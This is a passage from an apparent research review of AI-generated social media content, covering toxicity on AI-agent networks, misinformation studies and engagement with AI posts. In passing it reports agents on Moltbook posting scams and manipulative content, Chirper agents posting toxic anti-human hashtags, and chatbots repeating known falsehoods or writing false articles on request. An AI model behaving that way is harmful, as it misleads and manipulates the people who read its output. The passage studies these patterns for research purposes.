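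10a Labs used a language model to sort the posts. Its staff checked about 400 of them and found that the model was least reliable on the manipulative category, which may include posts that don't belong there. A cybersecurity expert also reviewed the posts that the model had flagged as malicious, which makes the 1.5% figure more trustworthy than the others. The toxic share could be slightly low, because a post that was both insulting and malicious counted only as malicious. The samples also differ. 10a Labs covered only posts from a seventeen-day period, while Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and covered a longer period.

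Neither study applied its method to a human platform, so we can't tell from the 27.6% figure whether Moltbook is worse than Reddit. A human forum with as many cryptocurrency promotions might do just as badly.

Chakraborty and colleagues compared AI posts with human ones, but only loosely. They used 485 Moltbook threads on the same four broad subjects as their Reddit posts, without matching individual threads. None of those subjects is economics, where Zerhoudi and colleagues rated nearly half of the items malicious. So the sample may have missed much of the worst material, although Detoxify might not have flagged it.

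Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*, matched the two sites more closely by choosing five communities with the same names on both, including "philosophy," "trading" and "offmychest," where people go to vent. They collected 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit over the same two weeks. They measured tone with LIWC, software that calculates the percentage of a text's words that appear on lists for categories such as anger or swearing.

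Anger words were 77% rarer in Moltbook posts than in Reddit posts, and 81% rarer in comments. Swearing was over 90% rarer in both. Polite expressions were also 68% to 75% rarer. The agents expressed less of most kinds of emotion, so their low toxicity is not evidence of warmth. These counts rely on word lists, which miss threats made in calm language, but they give some independent support to Chakraborty and colleagues' finding.

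| Study | Moltbook material | Method | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Similarity to posts labeled by experts | 27.6% flagged, including 3.1% toxic | None |
| *When Agents Talk* | 228,684 posts | Language model with some human review | 18.3% flagged, including 3.7% toxic | None |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | 12,701 comments | Detoxify | Mean score of 0.013 | Reddit threads on similar subjects, 0.108 |
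| Goyal and colleagues | 73,899 posts and comments | Word lists | Anger words 77% to 81% rarer | Five Reddit communities with the same names |

(Another paper reports a figure that is easy to confuse with the 27.6%. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) classifies 28.7% of Moltbook posts as "safety-related," but that is a count of topics, and it includes posts about AI consciousness.)

Moltbook agents are probably less abusive than Reddit users, but a sizable minority of the agents' posts seem to be harmful in other ways. The size of that minority is unclear because manipulation, the largest category, is also the hardest for raters to judge.

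### A few busy accounts

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 accounts produced 20.5% of the content the researchers flagged. One of the ten repeatedly posted near-copies of the same text, and another had 99% of its output flagged. Other agents rarely downvoted these accounts, which received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes in total.

Most of Moltbook's problem does not seem to come from the ten bad accounts. Dividing each account's flagged items by its flagged share, as reported in the paper, shows that the ten wrote about 276,000 items, or roughly a ninth of the sample. Their content was flagged more often than average, but removing it would lower the overall flagged share only from 27.6% to about 25%.

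A small share of accounts seems to produce much of the content on Moltbook in general. In Goyal and colleagues' data, the top 1% of agents wrote 47.7% of the content, compared with 13.5% for the top 1% of Reddit users. 10a Labs found spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts in one minute. Platform-wide averages therefore reflect what a few operators chose to run more than how a typical agent behaves. The differences in tone are more reliable in this respect, because Goyal and colleagues still found them after excluding the busiest 1% of authors.

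### Toxic agents on Chirper

Chirper is an older network for AI agents and resembles X. Hashemi and Macy studied 7 million English posts that about 32,000 of its agents wrote from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory prompt that gave them a personality, and all of them chose for themselves when to post, reply, like or follow.

Of these agents, 31% made at least one toxic post, but this doesn't show what share of all posts were toxic, because the agents averaged nearly 220 posts each. If every agent had posted equally often and been equally prone to toxicity, 31% of them would have had at least one toxic post even if only 0.17% of all posts were toxic. The true share could be much higher, since toxic posts tend to come in clusters.

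Humans were a major theme of the AI agents' toxic posts, often with the hashtag #KillAllHumans, but only 91 agents took part in that hashtag, compared with 1,833 for #AIRights.

Toxicity was spread more evenly across agents on Chirper than on Moltbook. Most of Chirper's toxicity came from the many agents with a moderate number of toxic posts, a pattern earlier research also found among people. The two networks are hard to compare directly because the Moltbook figure includes scams and manipulation as well as insults, and spam accounts can produce those in bulk.

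Hashemi and Macy also compared engagement, which they defined as the sum of likes, views and comments. Agents with at least one toxic post averaged more engagement per post than the others, but the difference was small, at a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.20).

Toxicity may not have attracted the attention, because an agent that posts constantly has more chances to produce a toxic post and may also be better known. When Hashemi and Macy compared each agent's toxic and non-toxic posts, 80% of the toxic agents got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic posts, while the other 20% got far more on their toxic ones. Toxicity therefore seems to have increased engagement for a minority of agents and made little difference for most. The audience was also entirely AI, so the result may not apply to people.

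### AI posts on ordinary platforms

None of these studies measures the toxicity of the AI posts that people publish on X, Facebook or Reddit, which are the ones most readers see. The laboratory results show how models write when researchers give them a neutral task. Moltbook and Chirper show how agents behave when people set them up and leave them to talk to each other. On an ordinary platform, by contrast, a person decides what to ask for, picks the version she likes and chooses whom to send it to.

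Records of chatbot use offer some indirect evidence about that person. In *ShareChat*, people's messages were generally more toxic than the models' replies, of which OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.2%. But on every chatbot service the researchers measured, the more toxic users also got more toxic replies. The toxicity of replies in private chats may also differ from that of posts, because people choose what to publish. Someone who asks for ten insults and posts the cruelest one, for example, publishes something more toxic than the average reply.

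One way to compare the toxicity of AI and human posts on X is to sort them with an AI detector and score both groups. Post length is one obstacle, because detectors need fairly long texts. A 50-word minimum, like the one Wu and colleagues used on LinkedIn, would remove most one-line insults from X, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

Using a detector to sort posts into AI and human could also produce this result by itself. Toxicity helped distinguish AI posts from human ones in Pagan and colleagues' experiment, and a detector that relies on the same clue will tend to count toxic AI posts as human, making AI posts look less toxic than they are. Records from the accounts that made the posts, or from the companies whose models wrote them, would avoid this problem.

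Images are a more serious gap, because Perspective, Detoxify and LIWC read only text. If someone used an image generator to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and posted it with the caption "Looking great!", the caption would score as friendly. Every toxicity figure above leaves out such pictures, though a single one could hurt its target more than many rude comments. AI could therefore make the text on a platform more civil while making harassment there worse.

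## False claims in AI content and human content

Nobody seems to have fact-checked a large set of AI posts and a matching set of human posts and compared the results. The available evidence is less direct and comes from one study that checked claims from archived websites, others that examined posts users or journalists had already corrected, and several audits of chatbots' answers. These studies and audits don't settle whether the average AI post is more or less likely to be false than the average human one.

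### Three ways for AI content to be false

Suppose the resident who is upset about her bus route asks a chatbot to write a post, and it adds that the route carries 4,000 passengers a day. She never gave it that number, and the number is wrong. This is an unprompted error, often called a hallucination.

Suppose a user asks the model for a post claiming that the council has secretly sold the bus depot, and the model writes it. The post is just as false, but the false claim came from the user, who could have typed it without help.

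Someone might generate a picture of a burning bus and post it as a photograph of last night's protest. The picture misleads because people take it for a record of a real event, though it might have been harmless as an illustration.

Progress in AI affects these cases differently. A more accurate model should invent fewer passenger numbers, but it will also write a more plausible post about the depot, unless it refuses to. A better image generator makes a more convincing picture of a fire. Research methods also differ in which cases they find. Fact-checking random web pages will mostly turn up errors in text, whereas Community Notes on AI content are mostly about pictures and video.

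### Checking claims from websites

The website study by Dolezal and colleagues, the closest thing to a direct test of AI text, found no significant link between AI text and false claims. People could easily misread that result as showing that AI text is as accurate as human text.

The study covered English pages from 33 months, August 2022 to May 2025. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to extract up to five checkable claims from the text of each page, such as dates and statistics, and to leave out opinions, predictions and anything vague. Then 50 annotators, hired through the research platform Prolific, each searched for evidence on the claims from five articles. They marked each claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence either way. About a fifth of the assignments overlapped so the researchers could measure how often annotators agreed.

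Months with more AI text tended to have slightly fewer refuted claims (a correlation of −0.19), but a pattern this weak could easily be due to chance.

The trouble is the size of the test. Fifty annotators with five articles each makes 250 articles, or fewer than eight a month, and the overlap reduces the number of different articles further. The standard 95% interval for a correlation across 33 months is also wide:

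tanh(artanh(−0.19) ± 1.96/√30) ≈ −0.50 to 0.16

Even if AI pages had twice the error rate of human pages, the effect could fall within that range. Suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of the claims on human pages and 20% of those on AI pages are false, and that AI's share of pages rises steadily from zero to 35%. The overall rate of false claims would rise by only 3.5 percentage points over the whole period, from 10% to 13.5%. If annotators checked 25 different claims a month, chance alone would typically move each month's rate by about six points.

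Under those assumptions, the expected correlation is about 0.16, right at the top of the interval, and a study of this size would find a significant result only about one time in seven. If AI pages were wrong *four* times as often as human pages, the expected correlation would be nearly 0.4, well outside the interval. So the study is decent evidence that AI text isn't wildly less accurate than human text, but weak evidence about anything subtler. (It's a bit weaker than this calculation suggests, since claims from the same page tend to be right or wrong together.)

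The test compares months rather than pages, so a larger sample would not fix everything. If AI pages were less accurate than human ones, but human pages improved over the same period, the monthly rate might not change. Comparing claims from AI pages directly with claims from human pages would avoid this problem. Dolezal and colleagues did make this kind of comparison for variety and sentiment.

I'd also expect the "refuted" category to miss many of a model's inventions.

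If a chatbot writes that a family bakery opened in 1987 and nobody has published the real date, an annotator will probably choose "not enough evidence," and the claim won't count as an error. The method also misses pages that mislead through framing, since each extracted claim could be true on its own.

### Misleading posts on X

For social media, the most detailed evidence comes from posts that already have corrections. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) covers every post on X that received a Community Note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025, a total of 82,076 misleading posts in more than 50 languages.

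The researchers used Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to find the AI-generated posts by checking whether each note referred to AI-generated content. It identified 6,024 posts, or 7.33%. They then used it to label every post's tone, topic, believability and potential harm, based on the text and any pictures or video.

| | AI-generated misleading posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
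| With an image | 54% | 43% |
| With a video | 33% | 26% |
| No media | 13% | 30% |
| Negative in tone | 61% | 72% |
| About entertainment | 19% | 10% |
| About politics | 39% | 47% |
| About health | 4% | 11% |
| Low believability | 77% | 62% |
| Low potential harm | 38% | 28% |
| Author's followers (mean) | 596,000 | 882,000 |
| Age of author's account (mean) | 6.9 years | 8.3 years |

The typical AI-generated post in this collection is less serious than the typical human falsehood. It's more likely to be a fake celebrity picture and less likely to be a false health claim. But about 5% of posts in each group were rated highly harmful, so the groups differ mostly in their shares of low-harm and medium-harm posts.

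The believability result needs more caution. Posts entered the AI group only if somebody noticed that they were AI-generated and wrote a note about it, so the most convincing fakes are probably missing. Gemma 3 was also told, before it rated the posts, that users had flagged all of them as misleading. Human coders agreed with its believability labels 83% of the time, but they compared posts it had rated high with posts it had rated low, which should be the easiest cases. The data end in January 2025, before the video generators that appeared later that year.

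Accounts that posted AI-generated misleading content were newer and had fewer followers on average, though their average was still 596,000. A few very large accounts raise the follower averages for both groups. Accounts in the AI group also had fewer posts in the collection (1.44 each, against 2.43), so repeat posting was less common among them.

For about a third of the posts, Drolsbach and colleagues could estimate the author's politics from the public figures the author followed. On a scale from −1 (Democrat) to +1 (Republican), the average was 0.274 for AI posts and 0.192 for the others. The difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to be much use in predicting any one author's politics. Authors' exposure to misinformation, estimated from the same follow lists, differed even less, at 0.608 for AI posts and 0.597 for the others on a scale from 0 to 1.

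AI-generated misleading posts also spread further. On average they got 40% more impressions, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than other misleading posts. Some of that could come from having more pictures or more entertaining subjects, so the researchers fitted a regression model for each outcome:

log(expected count) = baseline + β × (1 if AI-generated) + controls

AI-generated misleading posts got about 15.9% more reposts (β = 0.148, and e^0.148 − 1 ≈ 0.159), 19.3% more likes and 12.3% more impressions than similar misleading posts that weren't AI-generated. The comparison controlled for tone, topic, believability, harm, media type and month, as well as the author's follower count, number of accounts followed, account age and verification.

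These figures compare only false posts with each other, so they don't show that AI posts in general outperform human posts. They also depend on which posts get notes. A misleading picture that forty people see will rarely attract a note, let alone enough ratings for X to display it. If people add notes to AI pictures only once they are very popular, but to false claims about vaccines much sooner, the AI posts in the collection will look more viral even if the average misleading AI picture isn't.

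### Why 7.33% isn't a falsehood rate

Of the flagged posts on X, 7.33% were AI-generated. This is different from the share of AI posts that were false. It may also differ from AI's share of all falsehoods on X, since it covers only flagged posts.

To find out whether AI posts are flagged unusually often, we need to know how common they are among comparable posts. Call AI's share of flagged posts *f* and its share of comparable posts *a*. Then:

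flagging rate of AI posts / flagging rate of human posts = [f / (1 − f)] / [a / (1 − a)]

With f = 7.33%, the top of the fraction is 0.0791. The answer then depends entirely on *a*:

| AI share of comparable posts | How often X users flag an AI post, relative to a human post |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 times as often |
| 5% | 1.5 times as often |
| 7.33% | Equally often |
| 13% | About half as often |
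| 25% | About a quarter as often |

The same 7.33% could mean that AI posts are much worse or much better than human posts, depending on which row is right, and nobody knows which one is. GPTZero's figure for X was 13%, but it is for text from 2026, while most of the AI posts in this collection are pictures and videos from 2023 and 2024.

The optimist's reading has a different problem, because notes are a poor way to find AI text. If a chatbot wrote the rumor about the bus depot, a helpful note would explain that the council still owns the depot. The note's writer would have no reason to mention AI, even if she suspected it, so the post would count as human. Drolsbach and colleagues' percentages imply that AI accounted for about 9% of the flagged posts with images or videos but only about 3% of those without media. The lower figure could mean that people rarely use AI to write false posts,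 or that they do and nobody can tell.

Flagging is also a rough measure of falsehood. About 11.5% of proposed notes are published, according to earlier research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026). A false post can therefore have a proposed note correcting it and still be missing from a collection based on helpful notes.

### Newer evidence on images and video

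Chrysidis and colleagues' own data end a year later, in January 2026. They collected notes that called a post misleading and mentioned a picture or video, including notes that other users had not rated helpful. They used keywords and Gemma 3 to sort the posts into three groups: real media in a misleading context, edited media and AI-generated media.

| | Images (66,135) | Videos (86,131) |
|---|---|---|
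| Real, but misleadingly presented | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Most visual misinformation on X still consists of genuine images with misleading captions, such as a photograph of an empty bus with a false caption about rush hour. These posts are free to make, and the images don't contain the errors, such as malformed fingers, that can reveal an AI-generated image.

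AI's share is growing, though. Monthly counts of notes on AI images and videos have risen steadily, and the counts for video jumped after the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 came out. The shares of 16.3% and 12.8% are also higher than the roughly 9% in Drolsbach and colleagues' data, although some of that difference may come from including notes that nobody had rated helpful.

Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI media was overrepresented among viral posts, which they defined as the top 1% for the month by likes, reposts and replies. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all the image posts they studied. For video, the ratio was 1.25.

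Slow correction may be part of the reason. AI-generated videos got their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for real videos presented misleadingly, and the gap for images was similar. Once a note was written, raters reached consensus more often for the AI videos (about 36%, compared with 30% for the real ones), perhaps because it's usually easier to agree that a video is fake than to agree on what a real one proves.

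That advantage may not last. The researchers tested six automated systems on about 21,700 images from X. The most accurate was right only 70% of the time, and all six caught a smaller share of AI images from late 2025 than from early 2023. The share caught by RINE, a specialized detector, fell from 75% to 39%. If human note-writers are having the same difficulty, recent counts will miss more AI images than older counts did.

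More recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), which collects monthly totals from fact-checking organizations in the EU and Norway. In June 2026, 210 of these organizations' 1,361 articles, or 15%, dealt with content created or manipulated with AI, according to EDMO's *FIFA World Cup 2026* (2026). Examples included a video of a football fan dressed as Hitler and a picture of a Danish school class taking part in a Muslim prayer.

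EDMO (2025) reported that 12% of fact-checking articles in October 2025 were about AI content, then a record. The number of those articles was also 210, and the share was lower only because fact-checkers published more articles in total, 1,722. In between, EDMO (2026) counted 252 articles about AI content in December and 211 in February. These figures don't show a flood of AI fakes over that period, but they might if fact-checkers had unlimited staff, because an organization that can check forty items a month will check about forty however many fakes are circulating.

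### AI news sites

Some websites publish AI-written articles in bulk and present them as ordinary news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, calls these sites AI content farms. By March 2026, NewsGuard had identified 3,006 of them, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 each month. Pangram's detector flags candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts review them to remove false positives.

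This count includes sites based on how they produce and present their content, and it doesn't estimate how much of that content is false. To be counted, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI content without significant human oversight. According to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*, it must also fail to disclose the AI content and look as if people wrote it. A site could meet all of these conditions while publishing only accurate information.

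Still, there is good reason to expect false claims on AI content farms. At an ordinary newspaper, a reporter and an editor can catch a quotation that a model invented. A content farm publishes it without review, and an owner who earns money from advertising loses little from the error. We still lack a fact-check that compares a random sample of these articles with a random sample from cheap human-written sites, which also had a poor reputation for accuracy.

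### How accurate are chatbots?

Audits of chatbots measure accuracy more directly, but their results range from about 5% of answers being wrong to 45% having serious problems, mostly because the audits use different questions and scoring methods.

In one of the more favorable studies, Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), Mirac Suzgun and James Zou asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions in February 2026 about BBC stories published the same day. The best chatbots were right 94% to 96% of the time. Accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to answer in their own words, and it averaged only 79% for questions in Hindi. Over 70% of the errors occurred because the chatbot didn't find the relevant article or answered from a different one. When it found the right source, it almost always answered correctly.

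The researchers then slipped a small falsehood into some questions, such as a wrong attribution. Four leading systems had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 managed 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. Noticing the falsehood didn't guarantee a correct answer, either: Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. (All of these models now have successors.)

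The highest error figure comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions, and found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. But that figure includes sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions, which affected 31% of answers, according to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*. Hallucinated or outdated details appeared in 20%, which is closer to what most people would call a falsehood rate. Gemini did worst, with issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. A few months later, newer versions of Gemini were among the most accurate systems in Suzgun and Zou's test, which didn't score sourcing.

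NewsGuard regularly tests how often chatbots repeat claims already known to be false. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots did so 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of just over 28% for eleven chatbots in January 2026.

The rise from 18% to 35% doesn't necessarily mean that the models became worse at recognizing false claims. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that, over that year, developers made chatbots decline fewer questions and gave them web access. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the news never repeats a false claim, but it also can't help people find out whether the claim is true.

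NewsGuard's rate also combines errors with falsehoods that the user requested. NewsGuard tests chatbots with three styles of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. Writing a fake article on request is a different failure from misinforming a curious reader.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) probably offers the most useful comparison, because it tested search engines as well as chatbots. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies, then put them to six popular chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

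On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often, even though this rule favors search engines by counting one good link among nine bad ones as a success.

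AI summaries at the top of search results debunked the false stories most of the time, but they failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries usually debunked them, while Bing's usually didn't. Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures included useful context and links. The sample is small, at 30 questions per chatbot, and all the questions were in English.

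| Audit | What the chatbots faced | Result | Compared with non-AI sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | Known false claims, including requests to spread them | Repeated 35% | No |
| EBU, October 2025 | News questions | 45% with a significant issue, 20% with hallucinated or outdated details | No |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Known false claims | Repeated just over 28% | No |
| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Multiple-choice questions on the day's news | Best systems 4% to 6% wrong | No |
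| Stanford HAI, February 2026 | Similar questions with a false detail | Four leading systems 30% to 81% wrong | No |
| NPR, July 2026 | State propaganda, neutral and leading questions | About a quarter not clearly debunked | Yes, and chatbots failed less often than search links |

Chatbots still handle fake pictures poorly. In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave misinformation when asked about fake content and false claims online, sometimes even after Full Fact had published a correction.

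None of these audits measures the accuracy of AI posts. Auditors mostly pick questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong, and they test standard chatbots, whereas an operator may use one tuned for clicks, which could make it less accurate. More importantly, an answer becomes a post only when someone publishes it. The resident may know her bus route well enough to delete the invented passenger number. Someone who wants to spread the depot rumor can ignore three chatbots that debunk it and post the answer from a fourth that repeats it.

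## How much attention AI posts receive

The best evidence on attention to AI posts comes from LinkedIn, where an author's posts get slightly more engagement when they look more AI-written. In most experiments, however, people engage less with content labeled as AI. These findings are compatible because readers usually can't tell whether unlabeled text involved AI.

### Comparing an author's posts with each other

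For the LinkedIn study, Wu and colleagues collected 995,629 public posts of at least 50 words, published by 420,288 authors between June 2025 and February 2026. They used EditLens to give each post an AI score from 0 to 1, and measured engagement by counting reactions (such as likes) and comments, but not shares or views. Without view counts, it is unclear whether more people saw the AI-heavy posts or the same number of people reacted more often.

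Comparing all the posts at once could mislead. A famous executive gets hundreds of reactions whether or not a chatbot wrote her post, and if executives use AI less than job seekers do, AI will look unpopular. The main analysis therefore compares each post with the same author's other posts. This requires at least two posts per author, which leaves 559,149 posts by 106,968 authors. Slightly simplified, the regression is:

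log(1 + engagement) = β × (post's AI score − author's average AI score) + γ × author's average AI score + author's usual level + followers + month + weekday + error

The logarithm keeps a few viral posts from dominating. The median post got 76 reactions and comments, while the top 1% got at least 5,074.

A post that scores 0.1 higher than its author's average gets about 1.5% more engagement (estimated β = 0.152; e^(0.1 × 0.152) ≈ 1.015) and about 1.9% more comments (estimated β = 0.189).

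These effects are small. On the median post, 1.5% is about one extra reaction, and a 0.1 difference in score is already about three-quarters of a standard deviation (0.131). A post that scored 0.3 higher would get only about 4.7% more engagement.

The results also don't show that people who use a lot of AI are more popular. For each 0.1 rise in an author's *average* score, engagement was about 1.4% lower, although comments were about 13% higher. These comparisons between authors are less reliable, partly because follower counts were missing for 63% of the posts.

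### Length and links

Wu and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis on ten features that might explain the extra engagement, including length, links, emoji and requests for comments. For each feature, they estimated how much it changes as the AI score rises (a), and how much engagement changes with the feature when the AI score and the other features stay the same (b). The product a × b is the part of the association between AI score and engagement that the feature accounts for.

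For length, the product of a (0.291) and b (0.31) is about 0.09, which is about 60% of the total association of 0.152.

| Feature | Share of the association with engagement | Share of the association with comments |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 59.9% | 44.9% |
| Fewer links | 34.0% | 25.6% |
| Requests to comment, share or follow, and closing questions | 4.8% | 3.9% |
| Bullets, emoji and hashtags | −3.2% | −0.6% |
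| Sentiment | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| All ten features | 92.4% | 72.4% |

The negative numbers mark features that reduced engagement with AI-heavy posts. For example, those posts were slightly less positive in tone, and positive posts got more engagement.

Once the model includes all ten features, the remaining association between AI score and engagement is 0.012, with a standard error of 0.013, so it could easily be zero. Two posts by the same author with the same length, links, tone and other features received about the same engagement, whatever their AI scores. A small association between AI score and comments remained.

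Mediation analysis shows which features go along with both AI scores and engagement, but it can't show what would happen if an author added 100 words or deleted a link. It therefore doesn't establish that 60% of AI's effect comes from making posts longer. Someone who has just lost a job may write a long post, and her colleagues may respond to the news rather than the length. Similarly, a post that links to an article may differ in many other ways from one about the author's own work. The analysis also assumes that using AI changes a post's length, but an author with a long draft may be more likely to ask a chatbot for help.

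### The rival explanation

Authors may also save AI for the posts they care about most, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing posts by the same author controls for stable traits, such as fame, but not for differences in effort between posts. Suppose a consultant quickly writes a remark about a conference, then spends an evening with a chatbot writing the announcement of her new business. She posts the announcement at a good hour and asks her friends to comment. It will probably get more attention than the remark, but it might have done just as well without the chatbot.

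Wu and colleagues also followed 44,936 authors over time, splitting each author's posting period in half and comparing the two halves.

| Change from first half to second | AI score rose by at least 0.1 | AI score changed by less than 0.02 | AI score fell by at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement per post | +5.6% | +1.9% | −6.4% |
| Comments per post | +7.9% | +1.2% | −10.7% |
| Words per post | +6.8% | +1.3% | −4.1% |
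| Number of posts | +10.7% | −5.7% | +4.5% |

I doubt that AI adoption explains most of this. The average score rose from 0.412 to 0.579 for the 6,616 authors in the rising group and fell from 0.580 to 0.414 for the 6,314 in the falling group. Widespread adoption would have produced many more rises than falls. The median author had only seven posts, so many of the changes may reflect which three or four posts happened to land in each half.

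Chance probably doesn't fully explain the result. A 0.1 rise in an author's average score was associated with 3.8% more engagement per post, more than twice the increase found when comparing individual posts. Perhaps some authors were starting to take LinkedIn more seriously and changed several habits at once. They don't seem to have started asking for engagement more often, since about 7% of posts by authors whose scores rose did so both before and after.

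The gain for that group also depends on which authors are included. It was 3.7% relative to authors whose scores barely changed, but it fell to 0.9% and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included authors with just two or three posts.

### Who uses the most AI

Wu and colleagues also ranked authors by average AI score and compared the top and bottom fifths, with 21,394 authors in each.

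| | Highest AI scores | Lowest AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Posts collected per author | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Words per post | 173 | 144 |
| Posts with a link | 12.3% | 33.2% |
| Posts asking readers to share | 5.6% | 2.2% |
| Posts asking readers to comment | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Posts asking readers to follow | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Posts about politics | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Posts about work and employment | 18.9% | 12.3% |

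The heavy users posted about a third more often, so AI's share of posts is larger than its share of authors. They also wrote much less about politics, which somewhat eases the worry about AI political propaganda, at least on LinkedIn.

Average scores were higher in Brazil (0.589), Pakistan (0.519) and India (0.513) than in the United States (0.492) and the United Kingdom (0.480). The Brazilian average may be due more to how the detector scores non-English posts than to how much Brazilians use AI. Only 6% of the Brazilian authors' posts were in English, and authors who wrote in English averaged 0.483, slightly below the American average.

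### Experiments with unlabeled AI text

In an experiment, researchers decide which texts involve AI, so authors can't use it only for their best material. Marketing studies suggest that AI-generated text can itself be appealing. In *Understanding user engagement with cross-platform social media content*, Aldous, Salminen and colleagues (2026) had 892 people judge 30 pairs of posts, with one post in each pair written by GPT-4 and the other by a human. People preferred the GPT-4 posts, most clearly on Facebook and less so for the shorter posts on X and Instagram. *Generative AI outperforms humans in social media engagement* (2025) reports that even trained public relations professionals, given instructions and a cash incentive, couldn't match GPT-4.

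Conversation may be different from marketing. In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) put 680 Americans into groups of five on a site resembling Reddit. Each group discussed three topics for ten minutes each: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while each of the others had one of four tools: a chat assistant, ideas for starting a conversation, feedback on drafts, or ready-made replies.

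Møller and colleagues found that all four tools made comments longer. Comments averaged 19 words without AI and 29 with the chat assistant. The conversation starters also spread participation more evenly across the group, and comments written with them were more likely to get a reply. But every tool also led to more dislikes, and participants rated the discussion as less informative and lower in quality in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters. Participants also rated the replies to their own comments from 1 to 5, and these ratings fell most clearly in the groups with conversation starters, by 0.29 points.

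The AI tools may have made the comments worse, or they may have made participants suspect each other of using AI. Participants in the AI groups thought about 38% to 44% of the others were using it, compared with 14% in the groups without AI. Only 13% to 16% of comments in the chat groups directly overlapped with the assistant's text, so the ratings are mostly of human writing influenced by AI.

In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested readers who had less reason to be suspicious. They took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small version of Gemma 3, rewrite each one using four prompts. Then 214 people each rated one original and three rewritten posts, all unlabeled.

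Before the main experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that the rewritten posts would seem more trustworthy. The difference was 0.016 points on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.093 to 0.125). That is good evidence against an average effect much larger than a tenth of a point. The result for transparency was almost the same.

Participants then guessed which posts were entirely human. They recognized only 43% of the rewritten posts. Telling the model not to sound like AI made its posts slightly easier to recognize. People recognized 45% of those posts, compared with 39% of the posts produced by a plain request to refine the text.

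Some prompts did affect trust. Posts scored 0.23 points higher when the model was told to add an idea than when it was told only to refine the text. The model generated that idea, and the original author had never checked it.

### What labels do

In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026), Freya Seeger, Michael Wessel and Christiane Lehrer of Copenhagen Business School tested content labels in two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants. Participants viewed Instagram profiles with visual content labeled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated.

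Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that AI labels lowered engagement with identical content. For emotional content, such as a travel influencer's sunset, emotional engagement was about 46 percentage points lower with the AI-generated label and 24 points lower with the AI-enhanced one. For informational content, the drops were 27 and 13 points. Revealing the AI involvement only after people had seen the content softened the reaction to AI-enhanced posts, but not to fully AI-generated ones.

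These numbers come from people's reports of how they felt and what they would do, so they don't mean that a label would cut a real post's likes by nearly half. *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024) studied real behavior by comparing TikTok posts before and after the platform made disclosure mandatory. Across 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, those with AI disclosures got 7% to 8% fewer likes, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Creators who obey a disclosure rule may differ from those who ignore it, but the researchers' eight preregistered experiments also found that disclosure reduced engagement.

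Poor quality doesn't seem to explain the penalty for disclosing AI use. Carney and colleagues found that disclosure weakened viewers' sense of connection with the creator, partly because viewers assumed the creator had made less effort. The penalty was smaller when the disclosure suggested more effort.

Not every study finds a penalty. Tubefilter (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which labels made little difference. Lau, in *This Video Was Made by AI*, describes an experiment by Chen, Wang and Hao in which 479 people on a Chinese survey site saw a screenshot of a TikTok product video. Those who saw an AI disclosure thought less of the content's quality but were *more* willing to engage with it, perhaps out of curiosity. (A null result in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) is less relevant, because it compares more and less detailed AI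 labels.)

### What people see and what they believe

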